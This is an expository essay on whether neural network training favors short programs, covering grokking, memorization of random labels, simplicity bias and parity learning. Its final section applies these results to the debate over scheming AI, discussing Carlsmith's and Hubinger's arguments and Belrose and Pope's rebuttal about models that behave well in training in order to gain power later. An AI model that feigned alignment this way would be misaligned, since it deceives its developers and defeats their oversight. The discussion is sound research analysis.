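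The argument requires a strong generator, and some widely used ones are weak. A linear congruential generator multiplies its last number by a constant a, adds a constant c and keeps the remainder after division by m. In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025), Transformers learned to continue such sequences for values of a and c not seen in training, with m as large as 2^32. Tao and Barkeshli got similar results in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) for permuted congruential generators, which scramble the bits before output, even when the model saw only one bit of each number. The sequence length the model needed grew as √m, so quadrupling m doubled it.

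Those models trained on many sequences and read the numbers in order. A network fitting labels to shuffled pictures gets only one list of labels, without their original order, which makes even a weak generator much harder to detect. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) proves that suitable weights let a Transformer simulate the Mersenne Twister, a common generator, so the difficulty is not in representing the generator.

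### Memorizing first and generalizing later

A network can also memorize the training set and find the rule much later, which researchers call grokking. Power, Burda and colleagues discovered this in small Transformers that learned tables of arithmetic operations (*Grokking*, 2022). One operation was division modulo 97, where a/b is the number c for which bc and a leave the same remainder when divided by 97. The full table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, and the network trained on half of them.

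Training accuracy was almost perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half of the data barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to become almost perfect. Someone who stopped the run at 50,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorize.

The rule is much shorter than the table. Each answer carries log2 97, or about 6.6 bits, so listing the training labels takes about 30,700 bits, while a program for modular division is a few lines long. Power and colleagues gave every number its own abstract symbol, so the network received no information about numerical order. Storing an arbitrary assignment of the 97 symbols to the 97 numbers would add only about 500 bits to the program.

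The time the network took to generalize depended strongly on the amount of data. When it learned to compose permutations of five objects from 25% to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would make generalization take five to eight times as long. The time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tended to fall slightly with less data.

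The network did not generalize on some short rules within the limit of 100,000 steps. It only memorized x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even with 95% of the table in the training set. Power and colleagues remark that the data is "effectively random" to such a model. Yet the network did generalize on a longer rule that divides when y is odd and subtracts when y is even. Symmetric operations such as x + y needed less data than related asymmetric ones such as x − y, probably in part because a Transformer can easily ignore the order of its inputs.

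### Why weight decay can favor the rule

Weight decay had one of the largest effects of the training changes that Power and colleagues tried, more than halving the data needed for generalization compared with most of the others. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation of grokking based on weight decay. They use "circuit" to mean a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into logits, the scores from which the network computes its probabilities. They suppose that training can build two kinds of circuit, one that memorizes the training examples and one that computes the rule.

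Once every training answer is correct, larger logits can still lower the cross-entropy loss by bringing the probabilities of the correct answers closer to 1. Larger logits generally require larger weights. Weight decay adds a penalty of α/2 times the squared length of the weight vector, where α sets the penalty's strength. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits with small weights. Suppose that, to reach a certain confidence, the memorized table needs a weight vector of length 30 and the rule needs one of length 20. The penalties are then 450α and 200α, so training can lower the total loss by strengthening the rule and weakening the table, although both fit the data.

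Grokking also requires the network to learn the efficient circuit more slowly than the memorizing one. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one correct everywhere and one correct only on the training set. Gradient descent adjusted only how strongly each table contributed to the output. When the correct table was more efficient but its contribution grew more slowly, test loss fell late, as in grokking. When the correct table was less efficient, test loss never fell. When both contributions grew at the same speed, test loss followed training loss from the start.

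The account predicts that a memorizing circuit needs larger weights as the training set grows, because it has to store something for nearly every new example. The rule already covers the new examples, so at some critical training set size the two should need equally large weights. Varma and colleagues tested this with one-layer Transformers on addition modulo 113. To measure memorization alone, they trained networks on completely random labels, and the weights needed for a given logit grew with the number of examples. In networks that used the rule, the weights needed did not depend on the size of the training set.

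Varma and colleagues trained a network on the full table until it had learned the rule and reached perfect test accuracy, then continued training on a small part of the same table. When that part was below a critical size, test accuracy fell almost to zero. In what they call "ungrokking", training had replaced the rule with a memorized table, even though the rule still fitted the remaining data perfectly. The accuracy curves for different strengths of weight decay, α, nearly coincided, as their account predicts, because α multiplies both penalties equally.

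Varma and colleagues place the critical size somewhat below 1,500 of the 12,769 possible sums. A preference for short programs would put it much lower. Listing 1,500 answers takes about 10,000 bits, while a program for modular addition needs a short loop, plus about 600 bits if it has to store an arbitrary naming of the 113 symbols. Those 600 bits would list only about 90 answers. A different programming language could change this figure, but modular addition would have to take several thousand bits to close the gap. Weight size therefore predicts the outcome here better than program length does.

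Near the critical size, the two circuits can coexist. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended with middling test accuracy, 83% in one case. Many others stayed at a middling level for a long time before generalizing fully. The critical size varied between runs because different random starting weights led to circuits with different efficiencies.

Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues used none in the million-step run on division. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that gradient descent has some other tendency toward efficient circuits, which weight decay strengthens. They also expect real tasks to involve many circuits that differ in speed and efficiency, so the sharp switch may be specific to small arithmetic tables.

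Grokking also depends on the starting weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trace it to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights. Large weights fit the training set easily, but test loss is low only for weights of intermediate size. Using this explanation, they produced grokking on images, text and molecules and removed it from arithmetic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also found grokking outside neural networks, in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting smooth functions. They suggest that it can occur in any model fitted by trading off error against complexity.

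### Memorization time and generalization time

Larger networks can store larger tables, but size alone does not determine whether they memorize before they generalize. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) compared the time a network takes to memorize with the time it takes to generalize. They trained two-layer Transformers on half of the p(p − 1) possible questions in division modulo a prime p, and changed the number of weights by changing the width. They used weight decay and dropout throughout, trained for at most 5,000 epochs, and repeated the main runs with ten random seeds.

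Song and Ye first used Morris and colleagues' method on random labels to estimate that these networks can store about 0.785 bits per weight. Dropout and weight decay, which hinder memorization, may explain why this is so far below 3.6 bits. They made this estimate on very small networks, with about 5,600 to 20,700 weights, and extrapolated it to larger ones.

For p = 113 there are 6,328 training questions. The network chooses each answer from 115 symbols (the 113 numbers and two punctuation marks), so a table of arbitrary answers takes 6,328 × log2 115, or about 43,000 bits. By the capacity estimate, a network needs about 55,000 weights to store that table. The smallest networks that reached nearly perfect accuracy on both training and test questions had slightly fewer weights, so they had learned something more compact than the table.

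Somewhat larger networks could store the table but still generalized without delay. Only still larger networks consistently fit the training set before they generalized. At p = 113, a network of about 138,000 weights did so in all ten runs. Song and Ye therefore distinguish three ranges of size, in which networks fail to fit the data, generalize at once, or memorize first.

To explain the boundary between the last two ranges, they measured two times:

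- T_mem is the number of epochs a network needs to reach 99% training accuracy on random data with the same number of examples and the same number of bits in its labels.
- T_gen is the number of epochs it needs to reach 99% accuracy on held-out division questions.

T_mem depended mainly on f, the share of the network's estimated capacity that the labels would use. For f between 0.018 and 0.513, the measurements approximately followed

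T_mem ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.11 f).

The table applies the formula to the 43,000 bits for p = 113.

| Share of capacity used, f | Weights in the network | Epochs to memorize |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110,000 | 3,100 |
| 0.25 | 220,000 | 190 |
| 0.1 | 550,000 | 37 |
| 0.02 | 2.8 million | 15 |

A network filled to half its capacity takes about 85 times as long to train as one filled to a tenth. In Song and Ye's simplified theory, the increase comes from interference between examples that share weights. Their formula also implies that a network of fixed size needs more epochs to memorize more random examples. Attri and Guth found the opposite trend in their image network, which may have been further from its capacity.

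T_gen also falls as networks grow, but less steeply over most of the range that Song and Ye studied. Small networks therefore find the rule before they could have memorized the table, while larger ones memorize first. Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the network size at which the two times are equal had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the observed onset of grokking. It predicted the onset better than either the prime or the capacity estimate alone.

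However, grokking typically began at a size about 32% below the crossing point, so the predicted sizes were too large. One possible reason is that division questions are easier to fit than random data. At p = 113 and 138,000 weights, the T_mem formula gives about 1,000 epochs for fitting random labels, while Song and Ye's formula for T_gen gives about 190 for generalization. The network fitted the training questions slightly before it generalized, so it must have fitted them several times faster than random labels. T_mem is then only a rough substitute for the time a network takes to memorize real division questions.

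The delays were also far shorter than in the original experiment. In each of 24 combinations of prime and width that Song and Ye repeated, the shortest delay was between 0 and 16 epochs, or at most a few hundred updates. Power and colleagues' network memorized its training data in fewer than 1,000 steps but took almost a million to generalize.

### A limit on the size of the table

Song and Ye used their fitted formulas to predict what happens with larger primes, after refitting T_mem on a different range of f to get 2.94 × e^(15.5 f). This formula never gives less than 2.94 epochs, however large the network, while the formula for T_gen keeps falling toward zero. The two curves therefore cross twice, and consistent grokking should occur only at network sizes between the crossings.

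A larger prime narrows this interval. It lengthens the table, which slows memorization, and lowers T_gen because each epoch contains more examples of the rule. The crossings meet at p ≈ 168, where both formulas give about nine epochs for a network of roughly 1.8 million weights. For larger primes, generalization should be faster than memorization at every network size, and no network should grok consistently. The 95% interval for this limiting prime runs from about 149 to 193.

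The experiments followed the predicted trend, but delays still occurred beyond the predicted limit of p = 168. Five combinations of size and prime above that limit gave a delay in all ten runs, with primes of 173, 181 and 191. None of the sizes that Song and Ye tried did so at p = 193, 197 or 199, though some individual runs still showed delays at the largest primes, including eight of the ten for one width at p = 197. When Song and Ye measured the two times directly for primes from 173 to 197, the curves still crossed, contrary to the fitted formulas. The prediction is better read as a range of sizes that shrinks as p grows than as a sharp cutoff.

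Song and Ye list several other limitations. All the tasks were modular arithmetic, and the main comparison rests on ten primes. T_gen may include some memorization, since a network can memorize and generalize at the same time. T_gen and the observed delay also come from the same accuracy curves, so their agreement is not an independent test. Memorization appears two to fourteen times faster when training accuracy is measured with dropout switched off. Tests with different depths and scales of starting weights were inconclusive, and predictions for a new learning rate or weight decay need fresh calibration.

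At p = 197, consistent grokking returned with a smaller training set. With half of the table in the training set, no tested network size grokked in every run. With 40%, consistent grokking began at about 760,000 weights, and with 25%, at about 107,000. The program for division modulo 197 is the same in all these runs, so its length cannot explain why some networks memorize first and others generalize at once. Whether a network ends up with the rule or a memorized table depends on its size, the amount of data, the regularization and how long training continues.

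## Does easy memorization disprove a bias toward short descriptions?

A learner that ranked explanations purely by program length would also memorize random labels. Solomonoff described such a learner in 1964. It gives every program a starting weight of 2^−L, where L is the program's length in bits, so a 100-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 110-bit one. It then discards every program that disagrees with the training data and predicts with the rest in proportion to their weights. No computer can run this procedure exactly, but it shows what a pure preference for short programs would do.

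Given 50,000 random CIFAR-10 labels, this ideal learner discards all the short programs, because none of them outputs the right list. A program that stores the list has a starting weight of only about 2^−166,000, but the other surviving programs are hardly any shorter, and only relative weights matter. The learner therefore fits every label but does no better than chance on new pictures, like the Inception network. With the true labels, the code that Blier and Ollivier found indicates that there is a program more than 100,000 bits shorter than the full list, and the learner would give that program nearly all the weight.

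Fitting random labels therefore rules out a fixed limit on the length of the programs that training can produce, but training may still favor shorter programs when several fit the data.

### Hard limits and soft preferences

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls such a preference a soft inductive bias and argues that much simpler models with soft biases behave as neural networks do. One example is a polynomial with a penalty of γ^j w_j² on the coefficient w_j of x^j, where γ is greater than 1. With γ = 2, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty if it is on x and 1,024 if it is on x^10. If the data points lie on a line, the straight line has a lower penalty than any wigglier curve through them. If the points are noise, no low-order curve passes through them all, so the fit uses the heavily penalized high-order terms. A polynomial of order 150 with this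 kind of penalty fitted structured data reasonably well and also fitted pure noise perfectly.

Wilson also repeated the experiment with partly random CIFAR-10 labels, using a Gaussian process instead of a neural network. The Gaussian process fitted all the training labels, and its accuracy on new images fell steadily as the share of altered labels rose.

The polynomial favors low-order terms and the Gaussian process favors smooth functions, but both memorize noise when fitting the data requires it. A learner with almost any soft preference would do the same. These examples therefore show that memorization is compatible with soft preferences in general, but they don't provide specific support for a preference for short programs.

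To connect soft preferences to program length, Wilson uses an old bound on the error of a classifier h. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new inputs ≤ training error + √( (K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ),

where K(h) is the length of the shortest program for h and n is the number of training examples. For 50,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a perfect fit, a classifier with a 1,000-bit program has an error of at most 8%. One that takes 166,000 bits has a bound of 107%, which is no guarantee at all. This bound can separate a network trained on true labels from one trained on random labels, which the Rademacher bound could not do. Wilson cites a result by Lotfi and colleagues (2022) that limits the error of a CIFAR-10 network with millions of weights to 16.6%, with 95% probability.

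The bound applies to short classifiers however they were found. Wilson points out that the bound can weight programs differently from the training procedure. A tight bound therefore shows that a trained network has a short description, but not that training found it because it was short. The bound would also guarantee excellent accuracy for the parity rule if training found it.

### What random networks compute

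More direct evidence comes from networks with random weights. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis studied a network with seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output bit. Seven bits have 128 possible settings, so each function is a string of 128 output bits, and there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, such functions. The researchers drew 100 million sets of random weights and recorded the function the network computed with each set. Some functions appeared repeatedly, though the chance of drawing any function twice would be about 10^−23 if all were equally likely. The repeated functions had regular, compressible output strings.

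The researchers measured regularity with Lempel–Ziv complexity, since Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. The method cuts a string from left to right into pieces, each just long enough to be new, so strings with many repeats yield few pieces. Other measures of complexity gave similar results.

The results fit an upper bound of the form

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b),

where P(f) is the probability that random weights compute f, K(f) is the estimated complexity, and a and b are constants that don't depend on f. Valle Pérez and colleagues fitted a ≈ 0.38 and b ≈ 0. A function of complexity 100 then has a probability of at most 2^−38, or about one in 275 billion. For complexity 20 the limit is about one in 194.

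The bound is only an upper limit on a function's probability. It implies that complex functions are improbable, so any probable function is simple. But a function of complexity 20 could have a probability far below one in 194, or even zero, without violating the bound. Valle Pérez and colleagues cite an argument that functions drawn at random usually lie close to the bound, but this applies only to the functions that random networks usually compute. There could still be simple functions that these networks almost never compute.

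Solomonoff's ideal learner also has a guarantee in the other direction, because each function's shortest program gives it a weight of *at least* 2^−K. This lower bound ensures that the learner finds any short rule once it has enough examples. Nobody has shown that neural networks have a similar lower bound, and their failures on parity suggest that they don't.

The same experiments illustrate the ideal-learner objection. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained this network on 1,000 Boolean functions picked uniformly at random, and it reproduced all 128 outputs of every one. So a network with a strong preference for compressible functions could still memorize random tables. When trained on half the inputs of a simple function, the same kind of network predicted the other half much better than a learner that picked uniformly among all the functions that fit the training data.

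### Changing the strength of the preference

A correlation between simplicity and generalization could come from some other property of the network. To check this, Mingard, Rees and colleagues varied the strength of the preference for compressible functions while keeping the architecture the same (*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, 2025). They used ten-layer tanh networks on the same seven-bit functions and changed σ, the spread of the random starting weights. The preference was strong at σ = 1 and much weaker at σ = 8.

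At σ = 8 the preference was weaker, but the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. Even so, the networks typically computed complex functions, because there are so many more of them. The number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each falls as 2^−K, these cancel and every level of complexity has about the same total probability, as was nearly the case at σ = 1. If it falls only as 2^(−0.9K), the functions of complexity 100 together have 2^10, or about 1,000, times the total probability of the simplest ones.

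Mingard and colleagues then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors on those inputs. The network with σ = 1 generalized far better on simple targets, but the gap shrank as the targets became more complex, and both networks generalized badly on very complex ones. They also predicted how complex the trained functions would be by multiplying the probability of each complexity level under random weights by an estimate of how well functions at that level could fit the data. The predictions matched the main trends in 1,000 training runs with a variant of SGD. Training behaved roughly like drawing random weights and keeping those that fit the data.

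This is the best evidence so far that a preference present before training affects what training finds. It is much less clear that the preference is for short *programs*. A function's outputs on all 128 inputs fit into 128 bits, the space of 16 characters of text. Few programs in an ordinary language are shorter than that, and changing the language can easily change a program's length by more than 128 bits. Kolmogorov complexity therefore hardly distinguishes between functions of this size, and Lempel–Ziv complexity measures something narrower than program length.

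Parity on seven bits has a short description, but by the Lempel–Ziv measure it is closer to a random function than to a constant one. A one-line loop produces its outputs, which begin 0110100110010110 when listed in order. The Lempel–Ziv method cuts the full string into 13 pieces, compared with 2 for a constant string and roughly 20 for a typical random one. A network that avoids parity is therefore not avoiding a function that counts as simple in the experiment.

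Smoothness is another possible explanation. Teney and colleagues found that larger weights make random tanh networks compute functions of higher frequency, so changing σ changes both the frequency and the compressibility of the functions these networks tend to compute. Mingard and colleagues saw the same pattern in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where larger starting weights also worsened generalization. For MNIST they used the same complexity measure as Arpit and colleagues, the density of class boundaries near the data, which is closer to a measure of roughness than of program length.

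### Real data and language models

Goldblum and colleagues looked for a bias toward short descriptions in larger models and more varied data. They trained networks on labeled data sets, compressed the trained networks, and added the bits needed to correct their predictions. For most of the tabular data sets they tried, and for the CIFAR-10 images, the total was well below the number of bits needed to list the labels. This measures the complexity of the *data* and rules out the possibility that these labels are random.

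To test whether image networks' bias toward short descriptions extends beyond images, researchers trained them on records of advertising clicks and airline delays. They arranged each record as a grid of pixels, although neighboring columns in such data have no spatial relationship. The trained networks could still be compressed enough for a bound based on program length to account for most of their accuracy on new records. A preference useful only for photographs could not explain this result, though a preference for smooth functions might.

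Of the experiments by Goldblum and colleagues, those on language models come closest to measuring program length. The researchers defined a language of arithmetic expressions that generate sequences of numbers. The language was small enough that they could find the shortest expression for a sequence instead of estimating its length by compression. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave exponentially higher probability to sequences with shorter expressions, and the effect was stronger in its larger versions. Language models with random weights also favored continuations that kept the whole sequence simple.

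GPT-3 was trained on a huge amount of human text, in which counting and repetition are common, so its preferences partly reflect that text. The untrained models avoid this problem. But the experiment measures which sequences a model produces, while the claim is that training yields the shorter of two functions that fit the same examples.

### Comparing short and long functions directly

This evidence leaves out functions that have short descriptions but are not smooth, for which program length and smoothness give opposite predictions. The comparisons in earlier sections do cover cases where the two predictions differ, and they are evidence against a bias toward short programs. Networks learn and generalize linear rules with thousands of random coefficients, fail on parities that take fewer than a hundred bits to specify, and memorize labels for which a much shorter rule is available.

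On the last kind of task, the ideal learner would find the parity rule long before it had seen 1,000 labeled pictures. Listing their labels takes 1,000 bits, while a program for the parity of all the squares takes perhaps 200, so the learner would start by giving the rule about 2^800 times the weight of the list. Abbe and Sandon's network instead memorized all 1,000 labels. In *LLM-ERM* (2025), Transformers trained by SGD also overfitted when learning to test whether a number is prime, even with 100,000 examples.

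Program length depends on the language, so a small parity might have a long description in whatever language suits a neural network. But this can't explain why parity is harder to learn than a linear rule when inputs are long, because changing the language shifts each length by at most a constant. A linear rule on d inputs with random 8-bit coefficients takes 8d bits, while a parity over a random half of d bits takes about d bits. For large enough d, the linear rule is longer in every language, yet it is the easy one to learn. Even an approximation to the linear rule with a 5% error needs more than two bits per coefficient, compared with about one bit per input for the parity. Longer inputs don't make the parity any easier to learn. According to *Learning High-Degree Parities*, ordinary networks learn parities efficiently when the number of relevant bits stays fixed, but fail when the numbers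 of relevant and irrelevant bits both grow.

This comparison is still consistent with a weaker claim that training favors short programs among the functions it can reach, which depend on details such as the starting weights. But if we have to work out separately which functions training can reach, then smoothness, gradient signal and starting weights explain most of the outcome, and program length can only decide between functions that are otherwise equally easy to learn. Goldblum and colleagues could also answer that parities over many bits are rare in real data. If so, program length may still predict well what networks learn on ordinary tasks, because simple real-world patterns tend to be smooth and have short descriptions.

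### Other measures of simplicity

Several researchers still hold that training favors simple solutions, but they measure simplicity by something other than program length. The table shows what each measure predicts if training always ends at the simplest solution that fits. The parity in the table covers half of several hundred input bits, with plenty of examples. Networks actually fit the random labels but do not learn such a parity.

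| What training would favor | Random labels | Parity over many bits |
|---|---|---|
| Short programs | Fits them with a table | Learns the rule from few examples |
| Functions that many settings of the weights compute | Fits them | Learns the rule, perhaps from very many examples |
| A low learning coefficient | Fits them | Learns the rule, later if its weights are fragile |
| Fast programs or small circuits | Fits them with a table | Learns the rule |
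| Programs reachable in small, useful steps | Fits them | Does not learn the rule |

All five rows have the same prediction for random labels, so memorization can't help us choose between them. The last row differs from the others in its prediction for parity.

The simplest replacement is the probability P(f) itself, which is the share of random weights that compute f, or the function's **volume** in the space of weights. It doesn't require choosing a programming language, and it accounts for the results of Mingard and colleagues. It also accounts for an experiment that Wilson describes, in which Chiang and colleagues drew random weights until a draw had a low loss. The resulting networks generalized about as well as networks trained by SGD.

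Parity has a very small volume. Hahn and Rofin found that the weights that make a Transformer compute it are isolated, so that a small shift in them changes the function. The small volume explains why a network might memorize a modest number of parity examples, but not why more examples fail to help. Suppose a network has 100,000 weights and computes the parity whenever each weight falls in a range that a random draw hits one time in 16. The volume, or the probability that randomly drawn weights compute the parity, is then 2^−400,000. A function unrelated to the parity fits m examples with probability 2^−m, so after somewhat more than 400,000 examples, most random draws that fit would compute the parity. SGD is conjectured to need far more examples, since learning a parity of 10 out of 1,000 bits would take it 10^27 steps, each with a fresh example.

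So sampling by volume is a poor model of training for functions with a weak gradient signal. Valle Pérez and colleagues also found that the number of training steps grew almost linearly as the target became more complex, whereas random sampling would have needed exponentially more draws. Gradient descent is usually far faster because it uses local information that a sampler ignores, but on parity that information is almost useless.

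**The learning coefficient.** Singular learning theory refines the idea of volume. It studies Bayesian learning, in which every setting of the weights gets a probability that depends on how well it fits the data. As the number of examples n grows, a region of weights pays a cost of roughly

n × (average loss) + λ ln n,

and the region with the lowest total cost gets the most probability. The number λ is the learning coefficient. In simple statistical models it is half the number of parameters in use, so it behaves like a description length. In neural networks it can be smaller, because some changes to the weights hardly affect the output.

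*Simple versus Short*, an online essay, shows how simplicity and shortness can differ, using a learner that fits data with programs whose symbols a computer may sometimes misread. Suppose the program must give a wrong output at most once in 10,000 runs. If one misread symbol ruins the result, the chance of misreading it must be below 0.0001, which takes about 13.3 bits of precision. If the program instead reads the symbol in three separate runs and takes a majority vote, the result is wrong only when at least two of the runs go wrong. The chance of an error in each run may then be as high as 0.0058, which takes only 7.4 bits. As the required accuracy rises, the precision needed for a symbol protected by the vote approaches half of that needed for an unprotected one.

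A longer program can therefore be simpler in this sense. If protection halves the complexity of a 1,000-symbol program but adds 50 unprotected symbols, the total complexity equals that of 550 unprotected symbols instead of 1,000. The essay warns against assuming a basic link between the simplicity bias of Bayesian learning and any simple notion of description length.

For random labels, the loss term grows with every example the network gets wrong, so with enough weights and passes over a fixed list, fitting the labels gives a lower total of loss and λ ln n than guessing does. For parity, fragile weights raise λ, which delays learning the rule. But as examples accumulate, λ ln n grows much more slowly than a lookup table's loss, so a Bayesian learner would eventually adopt the rule, though gradient descent often would not. *Simple versus Short* says that the relation between Bayesian learning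 and neural network training is not understood, and that nobody knows whether training favors error correction.

Some short programs take so long to run that no network of fixed depth could imitate them, which suggests penalizing a program's running time as well as its length. A strong enough penalty on running time favors lookup tables, because searching a million sorted entries takes only about 20 steps, however long the entries took to calculate. On this view, a preference for fast programs should lead to memorization.

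But a circuit can compute parity faster than it can look up the answer in a table. It can compute the parity of 169 bits with 168 two-input gates in 8 layers, by combining the bits in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. A circuit that compares its input with the 500 or so training pictures labeled "odd" needs about 84,000 of these gates in 17 layers. A given neural network also takes the same number of steps whatever its weights are, because the signal always passes through the same layers. A penalty on running time therefore can't favor one setting of its weights over another.

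With some kinds of gate, limiting a circuit's depth can make parity require more gates than a table of examples. Theorists proved in the 1980s that if a circuit has a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates, the number of gates it needs to compute parity grows faster than any fixed power of the number of bits. A table of examples needs just two such layers. ReLU networks don't have this limitation, so it doesn't explain why they memorize. One hidden layer of about n units can compute the parity of n bits by adding up the bits and applying a zigzag function that alternates between 0 and 1 as the total increases.

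Some researchers argue that deep learning is a practical form of program synthesis, an automatic search for a program that fits the data. They define a program as a mechanism made of simple parts, each using only a few inputs. On this view, training searches for such mechanisms by adjusting weights instead of testing programs one by one.

The best evidence comes from looking inside trained networks. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small Transformer adds numbers modulo 113. The network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles with trigonometric identities. It then scores each possible answer c by adding waves of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) for a few frequencies k. If a = 50 and b = 80, the correct answer is c = 17, so a + b − c is 113 and every wave is at its peak. For wrong answers, the waves partly cancel. In 2020, Olah and colleagues found that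 a car detector in an image network combined earlier detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies.

These networks learned mechanisms, but not necessarily short ones. A programmer would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more. The Transformer's version needs the sine and cosine of 113 angles at several frequencies, which comes to 1,130 numbers if it uses five frequencies. A short formula can generate those numbers, but the network stores them in its weights. These examples also come from networks that researchers managed to interpret, and such networks may be unusual.

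For random labels, the hypothesis predicts that a network, like the ideal learner, ends up with something like a table, because no compact mechanism exists. Parity seems to be a counterexample, because it has a short description, as a chain of identical operations on two bits each, but training stalls on it. Supporters can answer that gradient descent has to build a program gradually, so it finds a complex program only if simpler programs along the way already lower the loss. Computing the parity of only some of the relevant bits doesn't help predict the label, whereas each term of a staircase function improves the predictions.

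This version agrees with the experiments on both functions, but it no longer measures difficulty by program length. It also lacks a definition of "program" for a network whose weights vary continuously. A network that stores a table can be changed gradually into one that computes with angles, with its behavior changing smoothly and no obvious point at which one program becomes the other. Without such a definition, predictions about which functions are easy have to come from the gradient signal and the leap, which researchers can already calculate for some functions without mentioning programs.

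## How memorization is used in the argument over scheming

Whether training favors short programs also comes up in a debate about AI systems that deceive their developers. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines a schemer as a model that understands how it is being trained and performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith puts the probability of getting a schemer at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed model that understands its own situation and is somewhat more capable than humans.

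During training, a schemer gives the same answers as a model with the goals its developers intended, so the training data can't distinguish them. Similarly, the parity rule and a table that lists the same labels both fit 1,000 labeled grids. Which model results depends on what training favors among models that fit the data equally well. People on both sides of the debate cite the fact that networks usually generalize instead of memorizing, but they draw opposite conclusions from it.

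### The argument from short code

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, argues that training favors schemers. He measures a model's simplicity by how much code it takes to write down the algorithm its weights carry out. He treats a capable model as having three parts: knowledge of the world, a procedure for working out how to reach a goal, and the goal. Any model that does well on hard enough tasks needs the first two, so only the goal affects which model's code is shorter.

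A model that shares its developers' aims has to contain a description of those aims, or of where to find them. A schemer can have any goal that extends far enough into the future, such as collecting gold coins, because such a goal gives it a reason to behave well until it has power. More complicated aims need a longer description, while the schemer's goal stays short. Hubinger concludes that training on complicated aims will tend to produce schemers. He doesn't know how many bits separate the two descriptions. He thinks developers could perhaps overcome a difference of 10 bits with modest measures, but that 10,000 bits might require a fundamental change in how they train models.

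This version of the argument assumes that training reaches much the same solution whatever path it takes. Hubinger calls the biases of training poorly understood, and he has a separate argument for the case where the path matters. He cites grokking as one piece of evidence for the assumption, because the network eventually settles on the exact rule. Varma and colleagues later weakened this evidence by producing ungrokking, and also runs that ended with different mixtures of the rule and a lookup table.

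Hubinger accepts that a schemer has to do more computation, since it must keep working out that good behavior serves its goal, so a preference for fast algorithms would make scheming less likely. But he argues that such a preference makes networks generalize badly, citing translation models in which the smallest network that fitted the training data had the worst test loss. However, the number of weights is only an indirect measure of speed, and small networks don't always generalize badly. In Song and Ye's experiments on modular division, the smallest networks that fitted the data generalized without delay.

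### How much a simpler goal saves

Carlsmith calls Hubinger's measure "re-writing simplicity", because it involves rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. The result depends on the language, and he doubts that the resulting constant can always be ignored. He prefers "parameter simplicity", the number of weights that a network uses for an algorithm, although he leaves open how to count them. An algorithm that uses fewer weights leaves more free to improve performance elsewhere, which he finds the most convincing reason to expect training to favor simplicity.

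That reason is stronger for some networks than for others. The small Inception network had spare capacity even when fitting random labels, so freeing a few weights would help it little. It would help a language model trained on far more text than it can store more. The two measures can also give different results, as they do for the Transformer that adds numbers modulo 113 using stored sines and cosines.

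Carlsmith then estimates how many weights a schemer could save. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complicated as honesty. Each concept takes at most a million weights, or a millionth of the model. But a schemer still needs these concepts, because it has to understand honesty to appear honest. It saves only the weights needed to turn a concept it already has into its goal.

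Storing a more complex goal may take very few extra weights. If the model has 2^50 concepts, a 50-bit label can pick out any one of them. At one weight per bit, a schemer with the simplest possible goal would need about 50 fewer weights, out of a trillion, than a model whose goal has a label of average length. At the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured, 50 bits would take about 14 weights.

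A 50-bit difference would matter only if the preference for short programs were very sensitive to length. Changing the programming language can change a program's length by far more than that, and Abbe and Sandon's network did not learn the parity rule even though it was roughly 800 bits shorter.

Carlsmith also finds the argument's prediction implausible. If training strongly favored the simplest long-term goal, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up wanting to maximize hydrogen just because that goal was the simplest. The usual explanation for a simplicity bias is that real-world patterns tend to be simple, so a learner that prefers simple patterns does well. This doesn't apply to goals, because there is no true goal in the world for a model's goal to match. He concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals, but that the advantage may be very small and that the disadvantage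 of their extra reasoning probably outweighs it.

### Counting the functions that overfit

Another argument for expecting schemers is based on counting possible goals rather than measuring them. Many goals would motivate scheming, but only a few specific goals produce good behavior without it. If nothing else distinguishes them, training should usually produce a schemer. Carlsmith himself relies on a looser version, in which the many ways to become a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously.

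Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay for the AI Optimists blog, answer the counting argument for scheming with a parallel argument about overfitting. Functions that fit the training data and fail on everything else vastly outnumber those that generalize. By the same reasoning, networks should almost always overfit, but they usually don't.

Their example is the addition of two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions from problems to sums is

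19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 10^430,100,828.

Fixing the answers to 992 training problems leaves about 10^430,096,561 functions. Only about one in 10^185,000,000 of these gets more than half of the remaining problems right. A learner that picked uniformly at random from these functions would therefore have essentially no chance of learning to add. Belrose and Pope report that networks Caballero and colleagues trained on 992 problems in 2022 did generalize to new ones.

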